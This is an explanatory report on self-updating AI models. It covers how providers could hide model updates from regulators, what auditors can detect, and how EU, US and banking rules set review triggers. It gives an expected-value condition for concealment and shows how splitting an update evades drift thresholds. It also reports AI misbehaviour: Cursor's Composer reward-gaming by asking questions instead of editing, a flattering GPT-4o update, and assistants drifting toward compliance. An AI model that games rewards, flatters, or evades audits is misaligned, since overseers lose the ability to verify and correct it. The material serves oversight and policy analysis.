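# How AI providers might hide model updates from regulators, and how audits can respond

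## What is a self-updating model, and why does it strain safety review?

A self-updating model is an AI model that keeps learning from new data while people use it, so its weights keep changing. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and turn an input into an answer. Safety review mostly assumes that the weights stay fixed after release. A reviewer tests one version, approves it, and trusts that the public will get the same one. A self-updating model violates that assumption by design. Ordinary models strain it too, because their providers revise them often and can alter their behaviour without changing the weights. A provider that must pause for review whenever it reports a material change also has a reason not to report one.

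### A bank and its credit model

Suppose a bank buys a model that decides on loan applications. The model reads an applicant's income, debts and written explanation, then answers "approve" or "refuse". As borrowers repay or default, the firm that built the model keeps training it on those outcomes, which changes its weights.

That firm is the *provider*, which controls the model and can change it. It is also the *vendor*, because it sells the model. The bank is the *deployer*. Before the bank's staff may rely on the model, a *validator* must check it. The validator may be a team inside the bank or an outside specialist, but must be independent of the people who built or bought the model. The *regulator* is the public authority that supervises the bank, sets the rules on validation and can punish breaches. An *auditor* later checks, for the bank or the regulator, whether the provider's account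 of its model is true. The bank is accountable to the regulator for a model that only the provider can inspect in full.

Banks already use model risk management to control such tools. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) describes a process in which a model is developed, independently validated, put into use and then monitored. The monitoring checks whether the model becomes less accurate as the world changes, for instance when a recession pushes up defaults, and it treats the model itself as fixed. A self-updating model changes at the same time as the world does. Nagaraj calls the stretch between the last formal validation and the model now in use the "Continuous Validation Gap".

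### When the weights move

Developers of today's large language models train a model, freeze its weights, test the frozen version and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that safety testing depends on this freeze. A government institute that tests a frozen model for dangerous capabilities tests the same model that users will get, and its findings hold until the developer releases the next version. Under continual learning, the research term for training that carries on as new data arrive, the model keeps changing after release, so the tests describe only the version that was first released.

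Nagaraj writes a single step of this learning as

W(t+1) = W(t) − η(t) · ∇L(W(t), B(t)) + ξ(t)

Here W(t) stands for the weights at step t, and B(t) for the latest batch of data, which for the bank is the loans whose outcomes have just come in. L measures the model's error on that batch. Its gradient, ∇L, points in the direction that increases the error fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate, η(t), controls how far they move, and ξ(t) is random noise from the training process. One step rarely matters, but after thousands the model may, without anyone having decided it should, treat self-employment or a short credit history quite differently from the version that the validator approved.

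The Oxford initiative describes a similar drift in a hypothetical coding assistant. Some users push back when the assistant refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate purpose. If training rewards user satisfaction, updates gradually make the assistant more likely to comply, even without an attacker, and the original refusal test no longer reflects its behaviour. Neural networks also tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Refusal behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else, so new training can overwrite it too.

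When an operator updates a released model, losing its paperwork may be a bigger burden than the computing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists that paperwork: benchmark results, a red-team review (a test by people who try to make the model misbehave), integration tests and, increasingly, an external sign-off. Each applies to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a method that lets a model update its weights while the released file stays the same. This might preserve the paperwork, but a validator who compared only the released file with the approved copy would not detect that the model had learned.

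### Changes outside the weights

For review purposes, an update is any change to what users get. A provider can change what the bank receives without training the model further, because a deployed system has several parts besides the weights.

| Part of the system | What it does | A change in the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before each request | A new line tells the model to treat gig work as unstable income |
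| Routing | Decides which of several models answers | Small loans go to a cheaper model |
| Safeguards | Block or rewrite certain inputs and answers | A looser filter lets through refusals that cite an applicant's postcode |
| Tools | Let the model call outside programs | The model gains access to a second credit bureau |
| Retrieval | Fetches documents for the model to read as it answers | A new lending policy replaces the old one in the library |
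| Stored memory | Keeps notes from earlier sessions | A note records that branch staff often overrule refusals of young doctors |

Stored memory is the part most easily confused with learning in the weights, since a system with memory also appears to learn from experience. In practice, memory is easier to repair. If a harmful note causes bad decisions, someone can find it and delete it, but according to the Oxford initiative, nobody yet knows how to remove a harmful pattern from weights reliably. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), a study of assistants that learn new facts from their users, recommends retrieval for facts that change often, need to be traced to a document, or may have to be removed later. It reserves weight updates for stable facts in constant use, or for settings without retrieval. In its experiments, learning new facts lowered retention by 3 to 4 points on facts that the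 updates had not touched.

Memory also reduces a provider's review work. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that each change to a model's weights calls for new evaluation and safety checks, and it tests an alternative on simulated banking tasks. The model's weights stay fixed while the system turns feedback from each episode into short written notes and retrieves them when relevant. The notes also transferred to other models.

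Large developers now sell versions of this. ChatGPT has had memory since April 2024, and in June 2026 OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new system that reads past conversations in the background and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers about a user. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a process for business customers, also called dreaming, that reviews agents' past sessions and reorganises their notes, either automatically or after a person approves the changes. Anthropic's Alex Albert told VentureBeat, as quoted in Claw Times, "We're not changing the model itself through dreaming." But the effect on behaviour can still be large. Anthropic reports that the legal AI company Harvey saw its agents' completion rates rise about sixfold in tests with the feature.

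Reviewers who look only at weights would miss all of this. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that, even with fixed weights, false or malicious notes can spread errors from one session to the next, and repeated changes to stored state can shift what a model refuses. It recommends that operators keep versions of both memories and models, and that auditors be able to check the rollback of each separately. At the bank, a validator could confirm every weight in the credit model and still miss a change in how the system lends.

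### How often models learn from their users

In late 2026, developers still usually deploy a frozen model and replace it from time to time. S&P Global (2026) found in February that most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights during use, contrary to a common impression. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likewise reports that praising or correcting a frontier model (one of the most capable models) in a chat does not change its weights. Retraining on user data every few hours is rare, but at least one company does it in a widely used product. Memory and retrieval are common. It is harder to establish how often providers change system prompts, routing and safeguards, because outsiders learn of a change only if the provider announces it or the answers visibly shift.

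The company that retrains within hours is Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. SpaceX's AI arm had acquired it by July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and making no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, on average. Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when it has a better than one-in-four chance of being accepted. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas most other providers released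 a new model every few months, according to the same account.

By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours: collect billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use, convert users' reactions into rewards, adjust all the weights, run a set of tests, and release the new version if nothing has got significantly worse. At full pace, this produces about 430 versions a quarter, and a validator who checked once a quarter would see only one of them. But each version's weights stay fixed while it serves users, so Cursor has a definite version to test and record, which it would not have if the model learned from every conversation.

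The same account shows how such training can go wrong without anyone intending it. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Training therefore pushed it to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate began to fall steeply until the team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. A credit model could fail in a similar way. Refused applicants never default, so a provider that trains only on repayment records could teach its model to refuse anyone doubtful, and the default rate would fall as a result.

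Among frontier models, Grok 4.20, which xAI launched in February 2026, comes closest to being described as learning continuously. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* reported weekly improvements from real-world use, and Aigazine described a weekly cycle with comparison tests before each release. Both are secondary sites, so this is weak evidence. Even if accurate, their accounts describe frequent retraining with a tested release each week. No frontier developer has publicly described a model that learns live from every user. The Oxford initiative judged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, though it also criticized developers for disclosing little about when they update their models.

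*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) identifies forgetting as one reason continual learning has been delayed. If researchers solve that problem, it expects continual learning to undermine rules that attach to a particular model. In one attempt to do so, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues proposed a "sleep" phase in *Language Models Need Sleep* (June 2026) that would move what a model has picked up in context into its lasting weights. They say existing models lack this ability.

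### What published changelogs contain

Even without continual learning, reviewers have many model updates to keep up with. The Future Society, a civil-society group, studied 143 changelogs (developers' notes announcing changes) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. Its summary, *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, reports that 61.1% of updates could raise systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from a model's reach or capabilities, and that 4.8% focused on safety and security.

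These percentages come from sorting changelogs into eight types and matching each type to the sources of risk named in European rules, and do not measure harm. New features, greater capability and wider deployment all count as possible sources of risk, so a launch on a new kind of phone could be counted even if the model's answers stayed the same. (Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 143 changelogs, so the group probably counted something else.) The group also found that updated models scored on average 10.2% higher on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning than at first release. The sample is of limited use for studying concealment because unannounced updates do not appear in changelogs.

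### What an auditor can see and measure

How much an outsider can learn about a changed model depends first on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs and study the answers. With *white-box access*, the auditor can examine the model's weights and the internal signals it computes while producing an answer, and can retrain the model as a test. *Grey-box access* lies between the two and might reveal, for example, the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. *Outside-the-box access* covers material such as training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the provider's own test results.

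An auditor with black-box access to the bank's credit model might notice that it refuses more applicants than it used to, but could not tell whether the weights, a filter or the system prompt had changed. White-box access would show whether the weights differ from the approved ones, but not which loans the provider had trained on, because that information is in records outside the model. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the black-box tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

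An auditor also needs a measure of how far a model has moved. Distance between old and new weights is a poor one, Nagaraj argues, because a large shift in some directions leaves the answers almost unchanged while a small shift in others alters them a great deal. The alternative is to compare the answers themselves, on a fixed set of inputs that the firm and the validator agree on at validation. The usual yardstick is the *KL divergence*, which for an old distribution of answers P and a new one Q is

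D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over every possible answer y. Suppose the approved model approves a certain application with probability 0.9 and refuses it with probability 0.1, and the updated model gives 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.106 − 0.069, which is about 0.037 nats. The nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Identical distributions give zero.

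KL divergence does not behave like ordinary distance. The move from 90/10 to 80/20 is 0.037 nats and the move back is 0.044, so a model that made the round trip would have a total of 0.081 nats despite ending where it began. Splitting a move into smaller steps lowers the total. If the model passes through 85/15 on its way to 80/20, the two steps add up to only 0.019 nats, about half the figure for the single jump. Nagaraj therefore treats the running total as a measure of activity. To find out how far the credit model has moved from the approved version, a validator has to compare the two directly.

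Answers also vary by chance, so any test for change can report a change that did not happen or miss one that did. Its *false alarm rate* is the probability that it reports a change when there has been none, and its *detection power* is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. Say the validator submits the same application 100 times, with each answer independent of the others, and raises an alarm at 16 or more refusals. The approved 90/10 model would trigger the alarm about 4% of the time, and the 80/20 model about 87% of the time. A model that had shifted only to 88/12 would trigger it about 14% of the time.

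A daily test at that threshold would produce around 15 false alarms a year for a model that never changed. The validator can cut these to fewer than one a year by raising the threshold to 20 refusals, but the chance of catching the 80/20 model on any given day then drops to 54%.

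## Which updates must a provider report?

Most of the rules described here do not require a provider to report every update. Each sets a *review trigger*, the condition under which a provider must report a change or put it through review, and most let the provider judge whether a change meets it. The rules differ more in what a provider must do once a change meets the trigger. A European bank must eventually tell its supervisor about every change to the models behind its capital requirements, and it needs permission before using some changed versions. In California, a developer of the largest AI models only has to publish a report by the day of release.

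### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education and credit assessment. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The provider must repeat this assessment after a *substantial modification*. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Whether a change is substantial therefore depends partly on what the provider wrote in its initial assessment, so the same change may count for one provider but not another.

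According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a provider must reassess a substantially modified system even if it sells the system to no new customers and the current deployer keeps using it. For most listed uses, including credit, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. The firm behind the bank's credit model would therefore decide whether its update was substantial and, if so, finish reassessing the model before supplying the modified system. It would not need a regulator's permission.

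A change to a system that keeps learning is not substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must have assessed the change at that point. The recital is also stricter than the definition because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new software architecture, whereas the definition requires that compliance "is affected". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles, so a provider that had never tested an update's effects could argue that nothing showed compliance to be affected.

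Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a retailer's tool for ranking job applicants. The change is probably substantial if the retailer also starts using the tool to judge staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. Other changes are less clear. The retailer might only retrain the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which may shift its performance across demographic groups, or only lower the shortlist cut-off on a settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one that significantly changes the tool's accuracy. In each case, much depends on how broad the provider made its initial assessment, which Schnurr calls a strategic choice.

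A planned change to one system can also affect another system that hasn't been changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's software to score patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's ward monitor uses that score to set its alarm thresholds. The first vendor recalibrates the score on a larger population, as its change plan allows. The monitor now receives scores unlike those it was validated on, and its warnings may become less reliable. The risk to patients has changed even though neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

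In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on which updates providers must report and which they need not. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines sort changes by layer, from the model and its tools to safeguards and human oversight, and give examples of both, as European guidance on medical software already does.

The duty can also pass to another firm. If the bank substantially modifies the credit model, it becomes the provider of the modified system. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, then requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, explain known failure modes and give access for testing. A firm that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model must also have a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and access it needs. The credit-model firm would want the agreement to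 include notice of updates so that it can assess them.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include credit assessment according to National Law Review, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. An older credit model could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its provider reported no such change.

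From the same dates, high-risk systems must keep automatic logs. According to the European Union's *Article 12* page, the logs must record events that help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. An auditor could later use the logs to reconstruct what happened, but the article does not require the provider to send them to anyone routinely.

### General-purpose models in Europe

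The test of substantial modification needs an assessed purpose to compare against, and a general-purpose model usually has none. For the most capable of these models, the EU published a separate Code of Practice in July 2025, which providers may sign to show that they meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. A signatory gives the AI Office a *model report* explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use could all undermine it by changing what the model can do.

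If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model. It does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree. For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

The Code reduces the work for "safely derived models", which a provider makes from a model it has already assessed, for example by training a smaller model to imitate it. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* recommends extending this to updates, so that a provider whose update adds no capability and weakens no safeguard would not have to start its assessment from scratch. The article acknowledges that it is difficult to measure changes well enough to keep a large gain in capability from passing as a small one.

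Trials with real users are another uncertain case. Developers often give a random share of users an unreleased version and compare the results with those of the current one. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr finds it unclear how far the exemption covers such trials. High-risk systems have a regulated route for real-world testing, but general-purpose models appear to have none. A provider that reads the exemption broadly could serve a changed model to many people before it considered the model released.

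### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must give basic facts such as intended uses, languages and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without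 human oversight.

The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in a published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to report. The developer can change this test if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they need not write a framework, so they may have no published test. The law forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. They therefore run less legal risk by following a lax test than by ignoring a strict one.

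SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for purposes other than mainly developing or evaluating it. Updates to a model that a developer uses only internally therefore do not trigger a transparency report. But large developers must give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

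The count of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so continued training can bring a smaller model under the law. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2% of that amount every month. The model would cross the threshold in the sixth month, even if that month's update was routine.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version has the same trigger, a new or substantially modified frontier model. Providers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but this deadline does not apply to updates.

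Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The MONITOR Act would depart most clearly from California's approach, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. How many updates an approval rule covers depends on when an updated model counts as a new release.

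### Approving changes in advance: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for AI that changes after approval. The provider, in this case the manufacturer of a medical device, decides for itself whether a change needs a new submission. For devices cleared through the common 510(k) route, a new submission is required if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer must then wait for clearance before selling the changed device. It records smaller changes in its own files.

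This would be slow for a model that its manufacturer retrains every few months, and in 2022 Congress gave the agency power to approve changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change plan* (the FDA calls it a predetermined change control plan) for review with the device. In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan describe each intended change, include a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. The protocol sets out how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without a new submission.

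The plan for software that flags likely strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, as long as the retrained version still detects at least 90% of the strokes in a test set that the manufacturer keeps separate from its training data. The manufacturer can release a version that detects 92% and record the result, but a version that detects 88% fails the protocol and cannot be released under the plan. A version that also looked for tumours would be a different product for regulatory purposes, however well it performed, and would probably need a new submission.

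The AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance is similar, but the FDA examines the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. Under the AI Act, a credit-model provider writes and assesses its own plan, and could describe the permitted changes so broadly that almost no later update would count as substantial. The FDA discourages this by recommending a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. But even an approved plan does not show whether later updates followed it. If the stroke software's manufacturer recorded 92% for a version that scored 88%, the FDA would need the test data or the software itself to discover the discrepancy.

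### Numerical thresholds and the rule against splitting

Large banks in the EU may, with permission, use their own models to estimate credit risk, which helps determine the capital they must hold against losses. A lower estimate frees capital, so a bank gains from some changes to its models. Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sets thresholds for such changes based on risk-weighted exposure, which is roughly the amount lent, adjusted for risk.

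| Effect of the change on risk-weighted exposure | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Falls by at least 15% for the loans the model covers, or by at least 1.5% for the whole banking group | Obtain the supervisor's permission before using the changed model |
| Falls by at least 5%, but less than 15%, for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor before using it |
| Falls by less than 5%, stays the same or rises | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

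The regulation also lists changes that need permission or advance notice regardless of their numerical effect. A new definition of default, for example, can require permission even if the bank's capital hardly changes.

Suppose the bank also uses its credit model to calculate capital, and the loans the model covers have a risk-weighted exposure of €10 billion, out of €200 billion for the whole group. An update that lowers the €10 billion to €8.6 billion cuts exposure by 14% for those loans and 0.7% for the group, so the bank must notify its supervisor in advance. If the update lowers it to €8.4 billion, exposure for those loans falls by 16% and the bank needs permission.

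The bank might avoid asking for permission by making two updates that each lower the figure by 9%. Together they would lower it by about 17%, since 0.91 × 0.91 is roughly 0.83. The regulation therefore forbids a bank to split one material change into several less material ones, and requires a bank in doubt to choose the more serious category. A supervisor still has to decide whether two updates are parts of one change or separate improvements that happened to come close together. The bank's filings help because they include its reasons for the change, the independent validation report, the effect on capital, and the current and previous version numbers.

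Splitting an update would work just as well against a trigger based on a model's answers. A fall in the approval rate from 90% to 80% measures 0.037 nats in a single update. Split into two steps with a stop at 85%, it measures only about 0.011 and 0.008 nats. A rule that required a report above 0.02 nats would catch the single update but miss both steps if it compared each version only with the one before. It would catch the second step if it compared each version with the validated version instead.

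Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 expressly forbids splitting a large update into smaller ones. The AI Act gives some protection because it compares changes against the initial conformity assessment, so small changes can add up to a departure from it. SB 53 does not specify what a new version should be compared with. A frontier developer that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor has done with its coding model, could find that no version differed substantially from the last.

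### US bank supervision after SR 11-7

US bank supervisors use general principles instead of numerical thresholds. Under their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, they expected banks to validate material changes to a model and to review each model at least once a year. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance sets no fixed timetable for validation. The timing depends partly on how often and how much a model changes, and a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it takes extra care.

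SR 26-2 is also not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the guidance generally does not apply to smaller banks unless they have significant exposure to model risk.

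SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", but it covers other AI models. If the vendor built the bank's credit model on a generative language model, SR 26-2 would not cover it, but it would cover a conventional statistical score for the same loans. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew a 1997 document specifically on examining credit scoring models.

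The bank still has obligations for its generative model. Under SR 26-2, the bank chooses suitable controls for tools outside the guidance through its own risk management, and supervisors can act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poorly managed model risk. Fair-lending law applies whatever technology makes the decision, so the bank must not discriminate unlawfully and must be able to give refused applicants the reasons. None of these rules requires the vendor to tell the bank about an update, so the bank must secure notice by contract. In April the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

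### Who decides, and who has to wait

In every regime above, the firm that makes or uses the changed model is the first to classify the change. The regimes differ in how much freedom the firm has in classifying it and in what happens once a change meets the trigger.

| Regime | Who classifies the change | What the firm must file | Whether deployment must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk credit systems (from December 2027) | Provider, against its own initial assessment | New conformity documents, which it keeps for the authorities, and an up-to-date entry in the EU database | Until the provider finishes its own assessment |
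| EU Code of Practice | Provider | Updated model report to the AI Office | Until the provider finishes its assessment and report, for a deliberate change that triggers an update |
| SB 53, and RAISE from January 2027 | Developer | Public transparency report | No, but the report must be out by release |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturer, against a plan the FDA has approved if there is one | New submission for a significant change outside the plan | Yes, if the change needs a submission |
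| EU bank capital models | Bank, using set thresholds and lists | Application or notification to the supervisor | Yes, for a material change |
| SR 26-2 | Bank | Nothing | No binding rule |

Suppose the vendor makes a single update to the bank's credit model, retraining it on the latest year of repayments. The new version rates self-employed applicants as riskier, and their approval rate falls from 90% to 80%. It rates most other borrowers as safer, and the risk-weighted exposure of the loans it covers falls by 16%.

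Under the AI Act, whether this update needs a new conformity assessment would depend on the vendor's plan. If the documentation allowed yearly retraining as long as no group's approval rate moved by more than five points, the update would fall outside the plan. A shift of that size could well affect compliance with the data and accuracy requirements, and the vendor would then need a new assessment. If the documentation had allowed shifts of up to 15 points and the vendor had assessed their effects, the update would not need a new assessment. In December 2026, the vendor has no duty to carry out a new assessment in either case.

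The bank capital rules would require permission, because the 16% fall in the capital requirement exceeds the 15% threshold. The bank would have to apply, even though the vendor made the change and may at first be the only one who knows about it. The numerical test would not include the effect on self-employed applicants. If the new version had raised the capital requirement by 16% instead, the bank might only have needed to notify its supervisor afterwards.

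California's SB 53 would not require a report on the update. The credit model would count as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. Even if the vendor had started from another company's frontier model, the vendor would be a frontier developer only if it used that much computing power itself. A lower approval rate for self-employed borrowers would also fall far short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

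A different update could reverse these results. If a large developer made its frontier model much better at breaking into computer systems, it would probably have to publish a transparency report in California and, as a signatory, update its model report in the EU. A bank that used the model for lending would at most have to include the change in its yearly notification under the capital rules, if its risk estimates stayed the same.

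### Triggers based on compute, capability, behaviour and intended use

A compute trigger is the easiest to apply in advance. A developer can count the operations before it starts training, and an auditor can compare the count with hardware records. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a firm that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

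Compute is a poor measure of an update's effects. A new system prompt or a looser filter takes no training, and a short round of fine-tuning can change how a model treats a whole group of applicants. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg list ways to customise a model, including prompts, settings, document retrieval and further training. They point out that even changing the temperature setting, which controls the randomness of answers, can alter behaviour in ways that matter for compliance. They propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", which looks for risks that the modification introduces or makes worse. This would catch more harmful changes, but it would require the judgement that a numerical threshold was meant to avoid.

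Capability is a better guide to large-scale danger, since a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous however it acquired the skill. *Proportional oversight* recommends a full risk assessment for updates that add capabilities or features or bring a model to new platforms, and simplified assessments or exemptions for minor improvements. But an update can do harm without making a model more capable. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. When a user said they had stopped taking medication and had a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. A test of mathematics or biology would not have revealed the problem. Capability tests would also help little with the credit model, which could become less fair to the self-employed without any change in its overall performance.

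A trigger based on behaviour would cover both cases, whether the cause lay in the weights, the prompt or the routing. The bank could set a limit on what it cares about, such as approval rates for each group of applicants. It would have to choose the test applications carefully, because they would not reveal a change that affects only other kinds of applicant. The limit also has to allow for chance, because a test that usually catches a large fall in approvals can easily miss a small one. A general measure of how much outputs differ may respond more to a new writing style than to a change in who gets a loan.

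Regulators can often check whether a model's intended use has changed by reading documents, without running the model. This check also catches some changes that technical tests would miss, such as a hiring tool that begins to decide promotions with its weights unchanged. But the provider defines the intended use in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation, and can define it broadly. A new purpose is hard to identify in a general-purpose assistant that already serves so many, and Schnurr notes that an agent may start doing high-risk work that no operator deployed it to do. The check would also miss the retrained credit model, which still assesses credit. This is why the AI Act also tests whether a change affects compliance.

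The four triggers also differ in how much they depend on the provider's honesty. Training compute and new capabilities are hard to establish without the provider's records or access to the model, but a bank can compare approval rates on its own. If the vendor left its retraining out of the compute record, the bank might still notice that it was refusing self-employed applicants more often.

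## Why would a provider hide an update, and when does it pay?

A provider gains by hiding an update when reporting it would cost more than the penalties and other losses it expects from exposure. Most providers classify their own updates, so they can compare these costs before anyone outside knows the model has changed. The fines in California and New York are too small to outweigh the cost of a long delay, even if exposure is certain. The EU's fines can be large enough for big companies, but often not for small ones. Much therefore depends on how expensive a review is, and on what customers, courts and the provider's own staff would do if they found out.

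### What a provider loses by reporting

The most obvious drawback of reporting an update is delay, because a report can halt the model until a review is complete, as Nagaraj notes. The provider's loss depends on what it can serve in the meantime. If the bank can keep using the approved credit model, the vendor loses only the extra income the new version would have brought. If the model has been learning for months and the vendor kept no copy of the approved weights, it has nothing approved to serve and could lose all its income from the model until the review ends.

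The regulator may also reject the update. A supervisor can refuse a change to a bank's capital model, and the FDA can decline to clear a modified device. A vendor has the most to lose from review when it already suspects that its new version treats some borrowers worse, so the updates that most need checking can also be the ones that vendors have the strongest reason to hide.

Reporting an update can also expose valuable training data and methods to competitors, since a regulator's files can leak or end up in court. California's SB 53 reduces this risk by letting developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. According to AGORA's copy of the law, a developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

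Lawyers may worry more about the text that stays in the report. Suppose the vendor tells a regulator that its update lowered approvals for self-employed applicants from 90% to 80%. An applicant who sues two years later could use the report to show that the vendor knew about the drop. Hiding the update would leave less written evidence, though it would not change what happened to the applicant.

### What a provider risks by staying silent

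Business customers often build and test their products around one version of a model. An unannounced change can break their software or invalidate their checks, so many want fixed versions and advance notice. The bank in the running example may have told its supervisor that it uses a particular version for its capital calculations. If the vendor has secretly replaced that version, the bank's filing is wrong, and the bank has reason to claim damages and find another vendor.

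This pressure is weaker when customers cannot easily switch or do not care about the effect of the change. The vendor's customer is the bank, not the loan applicants who are harmed, and the bank might even welcome an update that quietly reduced its losses on self-employed borrowers.

A provider that hides an update usually has to make misleading statements about it, perhaps in a signed annual declaration, an answer to a regulator or a published account of its safety practices. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain the same ban on false statements about safety frameworks, and both excuse a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. An internal message showing that managers knew about the update would make that excuse hard to use, and every later statement that repeats the old version number adds another possible breach.

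### The condition for hiding to pay

Let G be what the provider gains by not reporting, which is mainly the income that a review would have delayed. Let p be the chance that someone exposes the update, F the fine, and L the provider's other losses on exposure, such as damages and departing customers. If the provider reports, it gives up G for certain. If it hides the update, it loses F + L with probability p, which comes to p(F + L) on average. Hiding therefore pays when

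G > p(F + L)

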